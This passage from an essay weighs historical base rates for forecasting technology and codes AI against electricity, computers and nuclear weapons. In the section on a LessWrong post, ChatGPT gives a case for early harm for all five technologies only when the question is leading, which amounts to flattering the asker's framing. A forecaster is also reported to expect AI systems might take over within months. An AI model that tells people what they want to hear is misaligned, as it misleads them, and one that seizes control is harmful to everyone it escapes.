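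The jumps also depend on the curve a researcher fits to the earlier data. The two trends for Royal Navy ships have 17 jumps if the expected growth is linear or exponential, and none if it is hyperbolic. The choice of measure can matter as much. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per kilogram of explosive, but it is unclear whether they improved on earlier explosives at all in energy per dollar.

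### The failures that nobody recorded

AI Impacts (2019) started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, and Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reports that the group paid $50 to $500 for strong examples. Because the researchers were looking for jumps, they call their frequencies a loose upper bound. On average, a trend they studied had a clear jump of more than a century of progress about once in 1,000 years, or a 1% chance per decade. The chance for an ordinary trend should be lower.

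Adoption records have the opposite problem, because they leave out technologies that failed. Comin and Hobijn's earlier dataset covers what NBER's *Historical Cross-Country Technology Adoption (HCCTA) Dataset* calls "major technologies", which are major because they spread. Patent records include many failed inventions, but Singh and colleagues dropped technologies with fewer than 100 patents. In 2016 Doyne Farmer and François Lafond collected cost histories for 66 technologies and set aside 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly. This made sense for testing forecasts of falling costs, but someone who took a base rate from the remaining 53 would conclude that costs always fall.

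Missing failures can greatly inflate a base rate of success. Suppose 20 of 100 technologies succeeded, and historians recorded all the successes but only one failure in ten. The record then holds 20 successes and 8 failures, so the success rate appears to be 71% instead of 20%. Dividing the recorded odds of success by ten would correct this, but usually nobody knows how many failures are missing.

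If failures are missing from the record at the same rate whatever their attributes, a logistic regression still estimates the effect of each attribute correctly, but it overestimates the overall chance of success. For technologies the rates probably differ, because expensive failures such as Concorde are famous and cheap ones are forgotten. Suppose 40 of 100 cheap technologies succeeded and 20 of 100 expensive ones did, so the odds of success were 2.7 times as high for the cheap ones. If historians recorded every success, half of the expensive failures and a tenth of the cheap ones, the odds would appear to be 13 times as high, and more data with the same gaps would make the forecaster more confident in that wrong figure.

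The best remedy is a list made before the outcomes were known. The catalogue of the 1851 Great Exhibition in London, which the economist Petra Moser has used to study innovation, describes thousands of inventions. A historian could draw a random sample and trace what happened to each one. This would be slow, and some inventions would have left no trace, but even a sample of 50 would give a rough success rate.

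### What counts as one technology

The number of cases also depends on how a researcher divides up past technologies. Comin and Hobijn have one series for electricity production but five for railways: length of track, passengers, passenger distance, freight and freight distance. Triulzi and Magee treat electric motors, power transmission and incandescent lamps as separate technologies, with k values of 0.03, 0.15 and 0.05, and have no case for electricity as a whole.

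The outcome recorded for a technology depends on how the case is defined. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and more than half by about 1920. Reaching half took about 80 years if the case is the electric motor, which Thomas Davenport patented in 1837, but less than 40 if the case is factory power from central electricity supply, counted from the opening of Edison's first New York power station in 1882.

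Splitting one technology into several series adds rows to a table but little information, because the series tend to rise and fall together. If n series come in groups of m, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. A hundred series in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.8, are worth about 24. Columbus's second voyage appears three times among the jumps that AI Impacts found, because it set a record for carrying passengers, messages and weapons across the Atlantic.

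Magee and his co-authors define a technology as a set of inventions that perform the same function using the same scientific principles, so LEDs and incandescent lamps are different technologies although both give light. A clear rule like this keeps a forecaster from splitting cases when it suits her, but it doesn't make her division right for every outcome. A firm deciding whether to rewire its factory, for example, had to consider motors, wiring and power supply together.

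### Attributes that already contain the outcome

People often describe past technologies in words that imply they succeeded. Benson and Magee quote Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis's complaint that terms such as "radical" and "disruptive" "define an innovation in terms of its effects rather than its attributes". A regression showing that disruptive technologies spread widely would be largely circular, because spreading widely is part of what "disruptive" means.

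The attribute "general purpose" has the same problem. A technology gains uses as it spreads, because more people own it and look for new things to do with it. Coding its range of uses from a modern history therefore partly records how far it spread. Comin and Hobijn, for example, apply the label to electricity, computers and the internet, which were all obviously general purpose by 2009.

This could create most of the apparent effect of breadth in the invented example. Breadth alone explains 86% of the variation in years among the six technologies. Suppose A, B and C each gained three points of breadth only after firms adopted them, so that their scores at launch would have been 5, 3 and 2. With those scores, breadth explains 17% of the variation. The forecaster has only a launch score for her new target, and comparing it with the later scores of past successes makes the target look worse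 than it is.

Cost has a milder version of this problem, because mass production lowers prices and a historian may record the price at which a technology became popular. Unit size is safer if the forecaster takes it from the first commercial models. Coding cases without knowing their outcomes, as described in earlier sections, works only if documents from the time survive.

### Limits on a technology

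Two studies of arms control identify attributes that may help forecast whether countries will agree to restrict a technology and keep to the agreement. In 2023, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe coded modern weapons technologies on two attributes: how easily an inspector can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. They argue that agreement is hardest when the uses are hard to distinguish and the technology is deeply integrated, because any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal other secrets. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth reviewed past attempts at arms control in 2022 and added three more factors: the weapon's military value, how clearly the agreement separates what is allowed from what is forbidden, and the number of countries that must take part.

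These attributes are sensible, and observers can judge most of them before an agreement exists. The outcomes are harder to judge. States banned the use of poison gas shells in 1899, broke the ban in the First World War, banned chemical weapons again in 1925 and agreed to destroy their stocks in 1993. A researcher could count this history as one success, or as a failure followed by two partial successes. George Downs and his co-authors pointed out in 1996 that states tend to sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, so high compliance may show that a limit was easy to meet. The record also leaves out technologies that nobody tried to limit.

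### Which outcomes have enough cases

A study of 30 independent cases has at least an 80% chance of detecting an attribute's correlation with the outcome only if that correlation is about 0.5 or more. Detecting a correlation of 0.4 with the same probability takes 47 cases. As a rough rule for yes-or-no outcomes, statisticians often ask for at least ten cases of the rarer outcome per attribute.

| Outcome | Record | What it can support |
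|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement in performance | 30 technologies with matched patents; 66 cost histories | Weighting or regression on one or two attributes |
| Spread between countries | About 104 series, from far fewer separate technologies | Regression on countries' attributes; one or two attributes of technologies, once somebody codes them |
| Spread among firms | Separate studies of single technologies, mostly successes | A rough range from a few close cases |
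| A jump of more than a century of progress | 38 chosen trends, with 10 events that clearly broke the trend | An upper bound on the frequency; one attribute at most |
| Success of an international limit | A few dozen attempts at most, many of them related | Comparison of individual cases |
| A lasting change in the growth rate of the whole economy | Farming and industry | Neither weighting nor regression |

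Improvement in performance has the best record because engineers measured it for their own reasons, and they did so for technologies that improved slowly as well as those that improved fast. The record of adoption by firms would be the quickest to improve. A forecaster could draw 50 technologies from old exhibition catalogues or trade directories and code each from documents of the time, which would give her enough cases for a simple regression, including some failures. Archival work can't provide enough cases of changes in the growth of the whole economy, because too few have happened.

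## Where AI falls on those attributes

A forecaster who wants a base rate for AI has to code it on attributes that past technologies also have. Some writers put AI close to electricity and computers, while others think its most important features have no precedent.

### The case for placing AI with electricity

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes the best-known case for comparing AI with electricity. In it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also call electricity and the internet "normal", so a normal technology can still have major effects. They reject the view that AI is like a new species that may soon become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people.

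*AI as Normal Technology* divides progress into four steps, and Narayanan gives an example of each in slides for a World Bank conference. Researchers invent the large language model, a company turns it into a code editor, individuals start making simple apps with it, and eventually people change how they get software. Each step has its own limit on how fast it can happen. If the steps took 2, 3, 10 and 15 years, one after another, making the invention step instant would cut the total only from 30 years to 28.

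Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from decisions where mistakes have serious consequences. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance claims, and found that most still relied on simple regression techniques that are decades old. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because each larger round of road testing had to be safe.

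This forecast allows for AI to keep improving. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. But they accept that it could be wrong, and think this more likely if AI starts to improve itself. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds "unless and until" there is such a break with the past. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he still expected the main effects to take decades.

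### The case for placing AI outside the record

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor have looked at the slowest users. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, hire technicians and train its staff, while a doctor can open ChatGPT. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use of AI by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

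These figures depend heavily on the survey question. In an American Medical Association survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, about 12% of doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023. A forecaster who relies on the 76% would code AI as a technology that most doctors adopted within two years, while one who relies on the 12% would code adoption as barely begun.

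The larger disagreement is about research. The AI Futures Project expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. AI laboratories are lightly regulated and good at using their own products, so they face few of the obstacles that slow down a hospital. The project predicts continuous growth that becomes very steep, not a sudden break. It also denies that two decades of work on self-driving cars reveal a natural limit on the speed of progress, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months and future systems might also need less data.

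Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a better design can't remove limits that lie outside the system, such as regulation. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the picture in *AI 2027*, where superintelligence appears in relative isolation in a laboratory, with the other picture, where each advance depends on feedback from real use. Both could be right about different fields. A computer can check a mathematical proof in the laboratory, but a new drug still has to be tested in patients.

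Other critics accept much of the forecast but object to the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology* (2026) grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035, but asks whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* notes that Narayanan himself seems to expect machines to take over much of people's work over a few decades. Electricity may then be a good comparison for how long the change takes, but not for how far it goes.

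Narayanan and Kapoor also made the testable predictions that AI won't do much better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. This is some evidence against the prediction about persuasion, though giving to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests.

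### A model, a product or a field

The coding also depends on whether the case is a model, a product or the whole field. For example, a developer may replace a single model within months, ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and researchers have used the name "artificial intelligence" since the mid-1950s. Narayanan and Kapoor mean the whole field, which is why their title, "AI as Normal Technology", has no "a" before "normal".

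The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that 22% of American firms used AI, up from 18% eight months earlier. AI has taken about 70 years to reach that share counting from the 1950s, which is much slower than the electric motor, but less than four years counting from ChatGPT. Some of these firms, however, were using older kinds of AI before ChatGPT.

Both percentages come from the same Census Bureau question, but older figures come from a narrower one that asked only about AI in producing goods or services. That figure was roughly 10% before the Bureau broadened the question in late 2025 to cover any business function. The jump between the two series comes mostly from the change in wording.

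Use has also grown faster than reported benefits. In a McKinsey survey from August 2026, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. This fits the idea that firms start using a technology long before they reorganise around it. But the figures are self-reported, and one year is a short time for earnings to respond.

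Figures for individuals are similarly open to interpretation. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer cost far more, and that generative AI accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

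A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Facebook or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor note that social networks are of little use until other people join, and that Netflix charged a subscription. Two months is also too short for anyone to change how they work. The chart does show that a developer can now offer a new product to almost everyone at once, which makers of electric motors could never do.

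### Prices, investment and improvement

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen much faster than prices in the earlier record. In March 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a fixed score on various tests was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 per year. Even a ninefold yearly fall gives a rate k of 2.2, compared with 0.65 for optical communication, the fastest of the 30 technologies with matched patents. But a fixed test score doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of useful work, and a firm's bill can rise if newer products use more computing per request.

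The length of tasks that AI can complete has also grown quickly. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both put the doubling time at about four months, which gives a k of 2.1. But METR's current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. This k is also beyond the range recorded for earlier technologies partly because nobody measured them this way.

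AI investment is huge in dollars but not unprecedented as a share of the economy. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to the *Financial Times*. That is a little over 2% of American output, and some of the money goes abroad. Britain spent about 7% of its national income on railways in 1847. Coding investment in dollars rather than as a share of output therefore moves AI from near the railways to beyond any past case.

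### Tests for a general-purpose technology

Economists usually look for three marks of a general-purpose technology: many industries use it, it keeps improving, and it leads to further inventions. In 2023 Avi Goldfarb, Bledi Taska and Florenta Teodoridis looked for these marks in American job postings and compared their approach with earlier tests based on patents. Machine learning and related data science were more likely to qualify than the other emerging technologies they studied. Job postings appear before a technology has finished spreading, so this test depends less on hindsight than a historian's label does, but the data predate ChatGPT.

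The results of patent tests may depend on how the researcher defines AI. In 2022 Kerstin Hötte and colleagues compared four methods of identifying AI patents and found that the four methods picked out largely different inventions.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues, economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, find that generative AI has the characteristics of both a general-purpose technology and an invention that makes research more efficient, like the compound microscope. They warn that the economy has historically taken a long time to absorb such inventions.

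Both sides already agree that AI has many uses, so none of this settles the dispute. The microscope is the more useful comparison because it sped up research without starting a runaway process. It helps scientists see cells, but they still have to decide what to study, and people still have to design the next microscope. The question is how much of that work AI can take over.

### AI's part in its own development

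Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, compared with under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Narayanan points out that level 5, the top of the scale, was still at 0%, and that even this level seems to mean full autonomy on single tasks, not an AI that builds its successor. He expects people to keep the work that nobody can specify as a task. He also notes that software companies now let AI write nearly all their code and still need engineers.

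A loop sustains itself only if each improvement leads to another at least as large. Suppose each gain brings a further gain r times its size. The total is then

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

times the first gain when r is below 1, and has no limit when r is 1 or more. Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In this simple version r would be between 0.1 and 0.2, so a first gain of 10 points would end up as 11 to 12.5. Cunningham and co-authors also find that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining.

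Anthropic's index doesn't measure r. A laboratory could hand over every task to AI and still have an r below 1 if it had to wait for computing power, or if ideas were becoming harder to find. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think ideas are becoming harder to find, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026). They estimate that progress has sped up but each further unit of it costs more.

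The same article quotes a report in which METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. This estimate is compatible with Naam's conclusion, though the two seem to conflict. If progress rose from 10 points a year to 15, AI would account for 4 of the 5 extra points, or 27% of the total, and r could still be well below 1. METR also relied on data that outsiders can't see, and on Anthropic's own measure of capability instead of the public one.

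### The coding sheet

The table codes AI on eight attributes and gives evidence that would help to settle each one.

| Attribute | Evidence for AI | Status | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of first use | Close to zero for anyone with a phone or computer | Measured; beyond the recorded range | For firms, audited costs of fitting AI into existing systems |
| Breadth of use | Job postings in many industries | Judged | Hours of use by task and industry |
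| Reorganisation needed | Quick personal use, little change in firms' earnings | Judged; disputed | Output of firms that redesigned work compared with firms that only bought access |
| Speed of access | Hundreds of millions of people can get a new product at once | Measured; beyond the recorded range | Already clear for access; regular use needs the same survey question every year |
| Investment | About $725 billion by four companies in 2026 | Measured; within the range as a share of output | Agreement on whether dollars or shares matter |
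| Improvement rate | Task length doubling about every four months | Measured; beyond the recorded range, in a new unit | The yearly cost of doing a fixed set of real jobs |
| Part in its own development | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development | Measured by the developer; only partial past counterparts | Independent trials of research teams with and without AI, given equal computing power |
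| Ability to replace human labour in general | Many separate tasks, few whole jobs | Without a past counterpart | Whether firms that automate every task they can specify still need as many people |

More data on past technologies wouldn't help with the last row, because they all score zero on it. The licence that no earlier technology needed presents the same problem. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, makes the point more generally: looking to history for guidance on a radical innovation is somewhat odd, since nothing like it has happened before.

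### Which technologies become the nearest

The two sides code AI differently, so they get different neighbours for it. The next table scores six real technologies from 0 to 10 on what a user had to spend, how much work or life had to change, and whether an organisation (10) or an individual (0) made the decision. The scores are rough guesses for illustration. The outcome is the number of years until the technology supplied half of factory power or reached half of American workers, homes or adults.

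| Technology | Spending | Reorganisation | Who decides | Years to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in factories | 8 | 9 | 10 | 38 (1882–1920) |
| Computers at work | 6 | 7 | 9 | 20 (1977–1997) |
| Electricity at home | 7 | 2 | 0 | 43 (1882–1925) |
| Computers at home | 7 | 3 | 0 | 23 (1977–2000) |
| Internet | 3 | 2 | 0 | 7 (1993–2000) |
| Smartphones | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 (2007–2013) |

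A forecaster who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor might score AI 2 for spending, because it is cheap to buy, but 9 for who decides, because organisations have to adopt it, and 8 for reorganisation. The nearest case is then computers at work, followed by factory motors. With weights of e^(−distance), the forecast is 22 years from the launch of ChatGPT, or late 2044. A forecaster who agrees with the AI Futures Project might score AI 1 for spending, 1 for who decides and 2 for reorganisation. The nearest cases are then the internet and smartphones, and the forecast is 7 years, or about the start of 2030.

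The shorter forecast is fragile, since adding just the home telephone raises it from 7 years to 11. The telephone might score 5, 1 and 0, not far from the smartphone's scores, but it took almost 70 years to reach half of American homes, partly because companies had to string wires to each house. None of the three attributes accounts for the wiring.

The two forecasts also concern different outcomes. If 40% of adults had tried generative AI by August 2024, even 7 years is too slow for occasional use. For work that firms have redesigned around AI, 22 years is plausible. Some of the disagreement over adoption would disappear if each side said which outcome it was forecasting.

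Forecasts of economic growth don't depend much on these neighbours. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public about the American economy. The median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and growth of 2.5% a year. In a scenario where AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, experts expected growth of about 4%, which has happened before. They also expected the share of people in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of the fall to AI.

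The experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Better measurements of AI's capabilities would therefore not resolve most of their disagreement. They would need evidence on reorganisation and on the demand for human work to narrow it.

### What the comparison implies

Even if AI belongs with past technologies, their history may not be comforting. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, argues that the largest technological changes harmed most of the people who lived through them. Health was worse for about 10,000 years after the invention of farming, while the harmful phase of industrialisation lasted closer to a century. The post accepts that both changes were good in the long run.

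The post widens its sample with ChatGPT's list of the five largest technological transformations, which added writing, metallurgy, and electricity (grouped with computing and telecommunications). When asked whether there was a plausible case that each was at first bad for most people affected, ChatGPT gave one for all five. The post acknowledges that this question was leading and that a more neutral version had drawn no mention of harms. A commenter objected that electricity and telecommunications spread fairly smoothly.

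The post also lists exceptions that it describes as good from the start: vaccines, sanitation, infection control, refrigeration, washing machines and bicycles. Counting these along with the five transformations lowers the base rate of early harm from 100% to 45% (5 in 11). The post suggests an attribute that separates the two groups: technologies that change production or give some groups more power tend to hurt other people first, while those that directly improve health or comfort don't. AI fits both descriptions, and the author found the attribute after seeing the outcomes.

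The post's strongest point is that early benefits are weak evidence about later effects. IMF (2025) gives an example from the British textile industry. New machinery at first increased demand for weavers and raised their wages. Then power looms mechanised weaving, and hand-loom weavers ended up working 18-hour days for collapsing pay. A forecaster who coded the effect of new machinery on weavers early on would have recorded it as positive, which was wrong for the next generation.

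The post gives its base rate with little confidence, because there are very few cases and the right class might instead be the appearance of a more intelligent species. It gives odds of 2 to 1 that, if AI turns out at least moderately well by 2040, people will widely agree that it did clear net harm for a time. Historians could test the post's claim by choosing the technologies before looking at the results, then measuring health and real wages over the same number of years after each technology's launch.

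### The nuclear comparison

People who write about governing AI often compare it to nuclear technology instead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. These works base the comparison on four main attributes: both technologies could transform society, have civilian and military uses, came from scientific breakthroughs and matter to the balance of power. Many also stress that both could cause a global catastrophe.

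These writers are forecasting whether states will agree on limits and keep to them, so the attributes they use do not include the cost of first use or the need to reorganise. AI can therefore be similar to office computers in a forecast of adoption and to nuclear weapons in a forecast of treaties.

The same writers concede that AI differs from nuclear weapons in important ways. Software is harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead AI development, and AI changes faster than institutions usually respond. Governments also have no shared view of the danger like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which has one use, AI has uses throughout the economy.

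Some writers handle these differences by comparing only one part of AI, advanced chips, with uranium. Chips are physical and come from few suppliers, so governments might control them somewhat as they control uranium. The comparison is imperfect because chips aren't radioactive, and anyone with a copy of a finished model no longer needs the chips that trained it. An independent trial in which inspectors tried to find hidden data centres would help to settle how good the comparison is.

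Others combine precedents, taking inspections from the International Atomic Energy Agency, scientific assessment from the UN's climate panel and safety standards from civil aviation. This resembles a synthetic control, but without weights or a measure of fit. Each institution also works in its own setting, and no past case shows whether the parts would function together.

Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ. Governments may take the failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy as a warning against proposals that lock in one country's lead. The plan also shows that serious people once considered very ambitious controls. Both are good uses of history, but neither requires estimating a probability. Hatz's review can't show that nuclear technology is the nearest case, because it included only works that had already chosen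 that comparison.

### How fast a coding ages

A coding of AI can go out of date before it is published. In 2020, *Multitudinous outside views* guessed that Robin Hanson would compare AI with supposedly game-changing technologies that had not yet attracted much investment. By 2026, AI no longer fit that class. Hatz finds a similar shift among governance writers. Earlier works looked mostly at the years around the first atomic bomb, while more recent ones look at later treaties and inspections. She suggests that the best comparison may change faster than researchers can study it.

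AI's apparent coding on one attribute, its role in research, changed within two months. In September 2026, Naam saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating. By November, METR had reported an acceleration at Anthropic and attributed most of it to AI. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes forecasters revising their timelines in response, including Paul Christiano, who thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months. In the same week, the technology scholar Lee Vinsel called adoption so far "totally normal" in a talk, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026). Vinsel was describing how people learn from early users whether a tool is worth having, and faster AI research does not necessarily change that process.

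The scores for AI's improvement rate and its share of research work may need updating every few months, while the time a firm takes to reorganise probably changes over years. A forecaster can date each score and publish how the forecast would change if the fast-changing scores doubled. She should also compare AI in its fourth year with computers or the internet in their fourth years.
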